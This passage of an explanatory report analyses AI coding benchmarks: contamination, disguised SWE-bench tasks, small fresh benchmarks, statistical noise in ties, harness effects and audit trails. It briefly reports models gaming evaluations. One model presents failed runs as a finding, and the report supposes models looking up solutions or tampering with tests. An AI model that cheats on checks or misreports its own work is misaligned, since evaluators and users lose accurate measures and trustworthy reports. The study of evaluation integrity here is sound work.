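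However, rewording a problem may not remove all the benefit of earlier exposure, because a model may have learned the algorithm that solves it as well as the wording. Olmo 3's scores on MBPP rose after training on equivalent problems with different wording. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the absence of a fall in scores doesn't prove that the training data was clean, since their questions about the 40 papers came from documents that were definitely in the training data.

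### Disguising a whole repository

A bug-repair task in a repository gives a model many more cues than a short problem does, including file names, function names and code layout. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* disguises SWE-bench Verified tasks by altering them in four ways.

- A language model rewords the issue report, and another checks that no requirement has disappeared.
- A program replaces the project's own names with other plausible ones. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the model looks. The program translates the model's commands back into the real names before running them.
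- Functions and classes appear in a different order within the files that the reference patch changes.
- A language model rewrites the code near the bug so that it behaves the same way but looks different.

For the last two alterations, the researchers ran the benchmark's tests to check that the bug remained and nothing else had broken. Reviewers also inspected 100 tasks for each kind of alteration. Each model attempted three disguised versions of every task, and the scores below are averages over the three.

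| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four alterations, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but its fall isn't comparable with the others because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Scores on the full benchmark fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

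Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the issue report had almost no effect. This differs from the LiveCodeBench result, but the tasks are also different. A model solving a contest problem gets only the description, whereas a model given a reworded Django issue still has the full Django codebase.

In one Django task, a user complained that Django was overwriting a `get_FOO_display()` method they had written. With the original names, the model searched for that pattern, went straight to the right file and finished in 37 actions. With the disguised names, it took 217 actions, mostly exploring, to submit the same patch. Across the benchmark, more than 80% of the extra actions by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went into finding and reading code rather than editing or testing it.

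The new names could also have made the code harder for anyone to understand. A programmer can infer something about what a class does from the name "Query", but "Ledger" may be misleading. To check this, the researchers altered 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent GitHub issues, in the same way. All 110 were created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the alterations. If the alterations made code harder to work with in general, its score should have fallen here too. Its score fell only on the well-known benchmark, which suggests that the drop came from lost familiarity.

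But 110 tasks are too few to show that the disguise had no effect on the fresh tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's log-odds by 0.47. The same effect on the fresh tasks would have reduced the model's score to 11.6%, or about 13 solved tasks instead of 19. The standard error of the comparison is around 3.6 points, so the 95% interval includes a fall of that size. The test also covered only one model, which failed most of the tasks even without the disguise.

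The amount of work the model did is better evidence. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the fresh tasks. The text it had to read grew by 255% on SWE-bench Verified and 22% on the fresh tasks. If the new names were equally confusing in both sets, the increases should have been more similar.

This familiarity may be with the projects rather than the benchmark's particular bugs, as in the file-guessing test by Liang and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini also lost 4.6 points out of 100 on questions about three repositories that aren't in SWE-bench, again mostly because of the renaming. Disguising new bugs from the SWE-bench repositories would help separate knowledge of a project from memory of its fixes.

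The order of the models hardly changed when the tasks were disguised. GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks and trailed it by 0.6 on the disguised ones, but both gaps are small enough to be noise. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed far ahead, and its lead over GPT-5.4-mini grew from 26 points to 31. Three of the four models are smaller or cheaper versions, and none scored above 73% on the original tasks. Larger models might rely less on familiar names because they explore better, or they might rely on them more because they remember more.

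### Do ties break on recent GitHub issues?

SWE-rebench, a benchmark from the AI company Nebius, uses an automated system to turn resolved GitHub issues into tasks like those in SWE-bench (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025). The team tests every model five times with the same harness, and its leaderboard marks results on tasks older than the model's release.

Automation lets SWE-rebench add new tasks continually, but its quality checks are weaker than human review. It uses a language model to judge whether a task's tests are fair. On 413 examples labelled by people, the model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common answer. A lower score on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect faulty tasks as well as new ones.

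The early SWE-rebench results are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 beat its December 2024 version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified (39.7% against 35.2%), but trailed it by 0.6 points on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. This could mean that the newer version had seen more of SWE-bench, but it had led by 2.6 points on the January SWE-rebench tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues report that only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published percentages imply about 117 tasks in the January set and 105 in the later one, so that fall is also within the range expected from chance.

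By February 2026, the leading models had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported scores from a single harness. Seven of the models also attempted SWE-rebench's January tasks. The table combines his figures with January results from the news site AI-Radar and from Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. The February results come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* report.

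| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January (48 tasks) | SWE-rebench, February (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 43.8% | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 47.1% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 37.9% | – |

(The GPT-5.2 scores are for its high reasoning setting on SWE-bench Verified and its medium setting on SWE-rebench.)

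The range was 5.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13.8 points on the January tasks. Unlike on LBPP, the range in log-odds also grew, from 0.28 to 0.56, so a uniform increase in difficulty isn't enough to explain the wider range, but noise might be. With 48 tasks, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about seven points for the difference between two models in single runs, and somewhat less with five runs. Seven equally good models would then typically span 10 to 14 points by chance.

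The February results partly fit that explanation. GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 2.5 points, down from 9.6 in January. But Opus 4.6 scored 13.6 points higher than in January, so its earlier fall from 75.6% to 51.7% may not reflect lost recall. The February tasks may have been easier, and the team had also changed the test. According to AI Productivity, a website that reviews AI tools, the team replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on how much text a model could process, and stopped giving models worked demonstrations.

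The strongest evidence of a real separation is between MiniMax M2.5 and Opus 4.6. They scored about the same on SWE-benchVerified, but MiniMax M2.5 trailed by 12.1 points on the January tasks and 10.7 points on the February ones. If the two sets of tasks don't overlap, the combined gap is between two and three standard errors. But singling out MiniMax M2.5 after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, because it had the largest fall of the seven models in January. If the gap is real, MiniMax M2.5 may have learned more from SWE-bench's repositories than its rivals did, or it may be weaker on less familiar projects.

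The fresh tasks did not clearly break the tie between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on them and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.3%, a difference of about two tasks. If Gemini had ranked near the top of SWE-bench Verified mainly through recall, it should have fallen much further behind. But with only 57 tasks, the true gap could still be ten points.

Larger sets should help. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the team has moved from small monthly updates to bigger ones, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. The full set had reached 860 tasks by June, according to the dataset page by Andriushchenko (2026), a member of the team. The tasks are labeled by month, so researchers could compare repository repairs from just before and just after a model's cutoff, as Zhang and Stadie did with contest problems. But even in a test of two models, only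 the tasks created after both cutoffs are fresh.

### Tasks written from scratch

Even when a benchmark collects only recent issues, developers may have discussed the solutions earlier. Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark instead uses tasks that people wrote for the test and that no project had already solved. One task is to add a step to array and string slices in the ABS programming language, so that users can write `value[start:end:step]`.

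Scores on DeepSWE are far apart. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on newer coding benchmarks, gives 70% for GPT-5.5, 58% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash were much closer on SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.8% in Willison's figures and Opus 4.8 later scored 88.6%. If the gap between them in log-odds had been the same on DeepSWE, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored about 36%.

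Recall of SWE-bench answers could account for some of that shortfall, but so could the length of the tasks. DeepSWE's solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro, and a model can fail a long task at any step. Suppose one model completes each step 90% of the time and another 75% of the time. Their success rates differ by 15 points on a one-step task and by 35 points on a task with five independent steps (59% and 24%). The gap also widens in log-odds, from 1.1 to 1.5. Longer tasks can therefore separate models by more than the Rasch model predicts, even if neither model has seen any answers.

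Length less obviously explains the change in order at the top. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on SWE-bench Pro in the companies' own June figures, but trailed by 12 points on DeepSWE. Opus 4.8 may have memorized or guessed more of what Pro's faulty tests required. GPT-5.5 may also be better at long tasks or at working from DeepSWE's shorter prompts, and the companies' harnesses may have affected the Pro scores. Testing both models on newly written tasks that match Pro's in length and level of detail would show whether novelty alone reverses their order.

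## Could the models be about equally able?

The leading labs build their models in much the same way. They train large neural networks on public text and code, then reward them for writing programs that pass tests. Researchers move between the companies, and a method that works at one soon spreads to the others. If the data and methods are nearly the same, the models should be about equally able, which would be enough to explain their similar scores.

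Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, are consistent with the models being about equally able. The top score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026 in seven steps, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held the record at some point. The largest step was 3.2 points, so no lab took a large lead. Because the record rose by about 1.2 points a month, part of any gap between two labs' models comes from the time between their releases.

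Some models also tie on tests too hard for a ceiling effect. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62 each on its Coding Agent Index. A month later, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported scores of 65% for both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. On that scale, 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over.

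### What a tie on a combined index means

In November, Epoch AI reported that the two models' successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of its Capabilities Index. The index applies the idea behind the Rasch model to whole benchmarks instead of single problems. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

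$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. As with single problems, a score near 95% gives much less information about ability than one near 50%, so a nearly solved benchmark has little effect on the estimated difference between two top models. Suppose both models score 95% on an old test, and one scores 60% and the other 50% on a harder test with the same slope. A simple average would halve the 10-point gap, but the fitted index would keep most of the 0.41 log-odds difference that the harder test implies.

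The result is still uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about three points either side of a model's score. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about four points, or more than three months of progress at the rate above. Two models that roughly tie on the index could therefore still differ by enough for most users to notice.

The index also covers much more than coding. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split it by subject for the September models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall scores clearly did not predict the order in software engineering, although that order may be wrong, because a three-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

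Something similar may be true of the November models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields but still calls it bad at software engineering. The test averages 19 tasks per field, so the verdict on coding probably rests on few tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) uses a different mix of tests and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, about three points behind Fable 5.2. Whether these two models tie depends partly on which tests an index includes.

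### FrontierCode: a tie at 53%

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Cognition doesn't release the tasks, and it grades both whether the code works and whether a maintainer would accept it.

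Some requirements are "blockers", and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. A patch that meets them all gets a weighted share of the remaining points, for qualities such as readability. In one task, the model must add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the patch failed a blocker because it would break if a developer later changed where the function sends its output.

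In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks, and another leading system scored 53.5%. Easy problems can't explain that near-tie, since both systems lost almost half the available points. By October the best score on this version was still 54.6%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*.

Contamination is a weaker explanation here than on SWE-bench, but still possible. The tasks are private, but the projects are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a rule that gives a run zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution, which suggests that some solutions are online.

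The tie is also much less precise than the 0.1-point difference suggests. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score near 53% can be as high as five points, and by Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of the difference is about the same. So the true gap could be close to ten points in either direction. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning effort (a setting for how long the model thinks) and reports only the best setting's score. If scores vary between runs as much as in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, adjusted for the smaller number of tasks, the best of five equally good settings would score about 1.7 points above their average by chance, and a model with more settings would tend to gain more.

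Cognition has a commercial interest in the FrontierCode results. It sells Devin, an agent that runs on other companies' models and is one of the harnesses in the results. A benchmark that rewards acceptable code over merely working code also suits a company that sells such code. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they apply the figure to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another. Silas Alberti, a FrontierCode author, is sceptical of benchmarks. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cognition's use of Claude, he says that Cognition's engineers try each new model for a day because "we trust no eval".

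### Real-SWE: private code, but only ten tasks

Testing models on code that was never public is a better safeguard against recall. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from working businesses. In one, a billing service is issuing invoices without tax. The agent must apply each business's tax arrangement, respect customers' exemptions, query an outside tax service with both addresses, and file settled sales under the right invoice number.

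Specific Labs ran eight models eight times on each task, which makes 640 runs in total and 80 per model.

| Model | Runs solved, of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 16.2% |

The 80 runs cover only ten tasks, so they are less informative than 80 independent results would be. If all the variation came from the models' randomness, Fable 5.1's score would have a standard error of 5.4 points. If the model either always solved a task or never did, the standard error would be about 15 points, because all eight runs of a task would give the same result. Halfway between these cases, it would be 11.5 points. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four runs, which is well within the noise.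 Even the 22.5-point gap between first and last place is only about 1.6 standard errors in the halfway case, though a task-by-task comparison might give a more precise estimate.

Real-SWE doesn't separate the top models, but it can't show that they are equal either. On the older SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.2% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 80.0% in Vals AI's results, yet on Real-SWE Gemini succeeded in nearly twice as many runs as Sol. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so that reversal could be due to chance. The harnesses also differed, since Vals AI gave every model the same simple one, while Specific Labs ran most models in their developers' own coding tools. If the reversal is real, a 16-point lead on public bug reports didn't carry over to private business code.

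Specific Labs chose the companies, licensed their code and set the tasks. On the same page, it argues that tasks written by experts or generated by models aren't the work engineers really do. It therefore stands to benefit if private code looks harder than public tests and current agents fall short.

For Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the collected results are about as good a case for comparable ability as any pair of models has.

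| Test | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, all subjects | 164 | 166 | Lee |
| Capabilities Index, software engineering | 167 | 164 | Lee |
| Coding Agent Index | 62 | 62 | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 52% | 59% | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | 65% | 65% | Hong and colleagues |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% | 33.8% | Specific Labs |

Neither model wins consistently, and all the percentages are far below 100. But the rows are not independent, because a version of Terminal-Bench is also part of the Coding Agent Index. The models may be equally good at everything and differ in each row only because of noise, or each may be better at some kinds of work, with the differences cancelling out in the totals.

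### Equal totals, different problems

Suppose two models each solve 53 of 100 tasks. Their successes can coincide completely or hardly at all.

| | Same tasks | Unrelated successes | As different as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 53 | 28 | 6 |
| Only A solves | 0 | 25 | 47 |
| Only B solves | 0 | 25 | 47 |
| Neither solves | 47 | 22 | 0 |
| At least one solves | 53 | 78 | 100 |

In the first column, a user could swap one model for the other without noticing. In the last, the models share almost nothing but their score, and a team using both could complete every task.

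On SWE-bench Verified, the leading systems solved mostly the same tasks. In the results that Liu and colleagues analysed, the top two systems each solved 396 tasks and differed on only 36. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 165. Much of this agreement comes from tasks that all the leading systems solved or all failed. But even on the 164 tasks that some of the top ten solved and others failed, the top two would have differed on about 72 if their successes had been unrelated, twice the actual number.

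That gives some support to the view that similar methods produce similar models, but systems on this leaderboard often run on the same underlying model, as seven of the ten best did in BenchChecker's comparison. Memorized fixes and faulty tests also make systems succeed and fail on the same problems. Repeating the count on FrontierCode or Real-SWE with models from different labs would give better evidence.

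A single attempt per task can't separate different strengths from luck. If two identical models each have a 50% chance of solving a task, their results will differ half the time. Repeated runs make it easier to tell the two apart. If one model succeeds in all eight attempts at a task and the other in none, luck is a very poor explanation, since two models with even chances would produce that result in about one in 65,000 such comparisons.

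The two models that tied on Epoch AI's work tasks made quite different mistakes in Hong and colleagues' examples. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style. A few anecdotes don't establish a pattern, but a user would need to check the two models' work for different things.

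The choice of tasks can also help create a tie. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If GPT-6 Astra was worse at this task, dropping it removed part of Fable 5.1's lead.

### What the pass rate leaves out

Two models can solve the same share of tasks at very different costs. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task, about 40% less than Fable 5.1 for the same score. On Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, where both scored 53 in September, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Time also matters. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index. That is fast enough for an overnight job but too slow for a programmer who wants an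 answer while editing.

Models with the same score can differ in code quality even on a benchmark that grades it. FrontierCode gives failed patches zero, so a model's score is its pass rate multiplied by the average quality of the patches that pass. A model that passes 60% of the tasks with an average quality of 89% scores 53.4%, and so does one that passes 70% with an average quality of about 76%. Cognition reports both measures, but Epoch AI's chart of FrontierCode shows only the combined score.

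Models with the same average score can also differ in consistency. Suppose two models each succeed in 38.75% of their runs, as Fable 5.1 did on Real-SWE. One might solve nearly the same tasks every time, so its user soon learns which tasks to give it. The other might have a 38.75% chance on every task. In eight attempts at a task, it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding every time. The second model could be more useful if good tests can pick out its successful attempts, but otherwise its user has to check everything.

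Models can also reach similar scores by cheating, for instance by looking up the solution or tampering with the tests. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of its runs and another in 5%. If cheating always turned a failure into a pass, the second model would gain four points more than the first, which is more than the whole spread of the February scores on SWE-bench Verified. The second model would also be worse to work with, even if cheating didn't change its score.

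### What evidence would be enough?

Any claim of comparable ability should be limited to a specific kind of work. Evidence that models are about equally good at repairing short bugs in public Python projects doesn't automatically apply to changing a company's billing system across several services, as GPT-5.6 Sol's last place on Real-SWE suggests.

To test whether two models are about equally able at a particular kind of work, evaluators would need tasks of that kind from many projects, with sound tests and no public solutions. When private code isn't available, tasks that appeared after both models' training data was collected can help rule out published solutions. Evaluators would run both models several times on the same tasks, both in a shared harness and in each company's own, because a tie that appears in only one set-up may be due to the harness.

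Showing that two models are about equally able would also take far more tasks than the new benchmarks have. If two equally good models each solve about 50% of tasks, it would take about 860 tasks, with one attempt at each, to have an 80% chance of showing that their true success rates are within five percentage points of each other. A hundred tasks, as in FrontierCode's main set, would be enough only for a margin of about 15 points, or somewhat less with repeated runs.

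Finally, the models' scores should be equal within groups of tasks, such as long and short tasks or different programming languages, and at a stated budget. If one model does better on long tasks and the other on short ones, their total scores will stay equal only while the benchmark keeps the same mix of tasks.

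## How should models with close scores be ranked?

Most people who read coding scores want to choose a model, so the order matters more to them than the scores. If contamination raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would still be a good guide.

### Does contamination change the order?

Two studies of HumanEval and MBPP seem to disagree. Riddell and colleagues removed problems with close matches in the training data and found the same order among three model series, though they cautioned that a general conclusion might need more models. Matton and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that 25 of the 28 models they tested ranked differently on LBPP, their set of new problems, than on HumanEval.

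The two results are compatible because the first study had few pairs of models with close scores. StarCoderBase led the other two models on MBPP by more than 20 points. Those two were only 1.8 points apart, but both were trained on the Pile, which contained the same leaked solutions for each, so removing them was unlikely to favor either model.

Most rank changes on LBPP were also small, with 20 of the 28 models moving by two places or fewer. The published scores imply that 25 of the 378 possible pairs of models swapped order, and the HumanEval lead in those pairs was never more than 10 points. Although some of the swaps may be due to noise or to LBPP's greater difficulty, the results suggest that moving to unseen problems can overturn a narrow lead but rarely overturns a wide one.

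### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can have an unfair advantage even if it has never seen a test problem. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when only some developers train their models on the type of task in a benchmark. They don't consider this cheating, and compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for language models is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it.

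They tried this with 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. With the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. The Qwen 1.5 family had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but that advantage also disappeared.

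Familiarity with the format seems to explain much of the original lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer. When the prompt listed the answers as options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so memorization alone doesn't seem to explain that lead.

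Equal preparation also makes benchmarks agree more often. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Without ties, two benchmarks would agree on an average of 88% of pairs, up from 76%. If the extra training had only erased the differences between models, the rankings would have become more random and agreement should have fallen.

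But the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and those trained with more compute generally scored higher after fine-tuning. Much of the agreement may therefore come from ranking large models above small ones, which would be weak evidence for how to rank two frontier models whose scores differ by a point.

The choice of fine-tuning data can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points with the source. Their alternative needs only one problem with a known answer. They train the model first on that problem, then on the benchmark's own questions, where they reward the answer that most of its attempts agree on and don't use the correct answers.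 Changing the first problem changed scores by less than one point.

Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In published results, the further-trained versions had led the original model by an average of 27 points, but almost all of that lead disappeared. One version, trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Equal preparation can therefore remove differences in familiarity and still leave some differences in ability.

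None of these experiments used a coding benchmark. They would also be hard to run on the models at the top of the coding leaderboards, because some companies don't readily let outsiders fine-tune their models. Comparing models after equal preparation suits a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own code, but most users need a different comparison. A programmer who uses the model as sold also benefits from whatever practice its developer gave it, if that practice carries over to the programmer's work.

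### Four launch scores from one week

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and reported their scores on DeepSWE, the benchmark of newly written tasks. Marie (2026) compared the announcements in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. The table lists the launch scores alongside the results on Real-SWE, the ten private tasks on which Specific Labs tested the same models.

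| Model | DeepSWE, launch figure | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 38.8% |

Of the four models, the one that ranks first on DeepSWE scores lowest on Real-SWE, and the one that ranks last scores highest. Real-SWE is too small to establish an order, and DeepSWE doesn't establish one either, because its top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other. Even on a benchmark of 500 tasks, only a gap of nearly 4 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

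The four scores also come from different experiments. Marie found that the companies tested their own models and took many of the competitors' scores from public leaderboards or each other's announcements. Quoting a published score is reasonable if the set-up is the same. But a company may test its new model with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, after trying several configurations, and compare that score with an older or lower-effort one for a competitor's model.

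The same model can have very different scores in different companies' tables. On AutomationBench, another benchmark for agents, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%. Meta lists them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Both tables put Opus 5 first, but a reader who took one model's score from each table could find either model ahead by more than 19 points.

A difference in harness could cause a gap as large as the 8 points between Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1. GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by about that much between the shared harness and OpenAI's own. Marie also cites SWE-agent, a harness for coding models, whose developers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

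Using one harness for every model makes the comparison more even, but the harness can still suit one model better than another. Anthropic warns in its *Claude Opus 4.7* release post that the model follows instructions more literally than earlier versions, so old prompts can produce unexpected results, and it advises users to adjust their prompts and harnesses. A harness written for an older model could therefore understate the new one's ability. The release also added an effort level called "xhigh" between "high" and "max", and Anthropic recommends starting with "high" or "xhigh" when testing the model on code, so a score for Opus 4.7 is incomplete without the effort level used.

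The choice of benchmarks can also decide which model appears ahead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) opens with a table in which GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 82.7% to 69.4%. Opus 4.7 leads on SWE-bench Pro by 64.3% to 58.6%, but the post's main text gives only GPT-5.5's score, and Opus 4.7's appears only in a longer table further down. The first table also includes Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark, without a score for any other company's model. The German technology news site heise online points out in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* that such missing scores limit comparison.

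### Should every score have an audit trail?

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, November 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes coding scores. The trail would explain how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Publishers would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Companies would do the same for their internal benchmarks.

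Labs already publish warnings about memorization. The SWE-bench Pro row in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 table has an asterisk, and Ganhotra quotes the note as "labs have noted evidence of memorization". A footnote in the Opus 4.7 release states that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in three versions of SWE-bench. Without a second score for both models on the unaffected tasks, these warnings don't show whether Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead would hold there.

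Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published its audit findings without a label for each task. With those labels and each model's results, anyone could check how much of a lead, such as Mythos 5's eight-task lead over Mythos Preview, comes from faulty tasks. For now, outsiders can only calculate the minimum number of faulty tasks each model must have passed.

Checking successful solutions can change which model leads. *Recall, not reasoning*, from the security company Endor Labs, reports Claude Opus 4.8's results on the company's own benchmark, which tests whether code works and whether it is secure. In the Cursor harness, the model first scored 24.7% on security, just ahead of the previous leader, GPT-5.5, at 23.5%. After Endor Labs inspected the passing solutions, it lowered the score to 20.7%, which put the model behind GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the model's score fell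 from 23.5% to 14.5%. However, the new order is reliable only if GPT-5.5's solutions go through the same inspection.

A cleaner subset has fewer tasks, so its scores are noisier. Removing the 82 faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified increases the standard error by about 9%. Keeping only the 174 tasks that BenchChecker classified as clean for most leading systems increases it by about 70%.

Removing faulty tasks can still be worth the extra noise, because grading errors shrink the measured gap between models. At the error rates Datacurve estimated for SWE-bench Pro, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.8. If removing 30% of the tasks eliminated those errors, the standard error would rise by about 20% but the measured gap would grow by nearly half, so the smaller benchmark would separate the models better.

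Deciding which tasks are clean is harder. In the Pro audit, the engineers judged more tasks broken than OpenAI's agent-assisted review did, and the two reviews agreed in only 74% of the categories that the agents had flagged. A company could therefore choose the definition under which its own model does best. Starting an audit from one model's failures also favors that model, because removing tasks it failed can only raise its score, while a rival may lose tasks it solved. It is fairer to set the rules beforehand and have people review the tasks without seeing which models passed.

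Careful review also takes a lot of work. Five engineers looked at each of the 286 flagged tasks, which make up only 39% of the benchmark. That added 1,430 reviews to the automated checks and agents' investigations.

Publishing the results can also leak the answers, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did with the function name in the pylint task. Labels alone would reveal much less than a full explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests publishing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping a separate test set private. It also recommends sharing records of models' attempts, and gives SWE-bench as an example. After people discovered that models could find fixes in the projects' version histories, they used SWE-bench's public logs to measure how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard.

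### A complete comparison of two models

In this invented comparison, Model A scores 95% and Model B scores 94% on 500 repository repairs, using the same harness and one attempt per task. Before looking at the results, the evaluator decides that a gap of up to three points is too small to matter. The last column gives a 90% interval for A's lead, with negative numbers where B is ahead. The models count as equal only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3.

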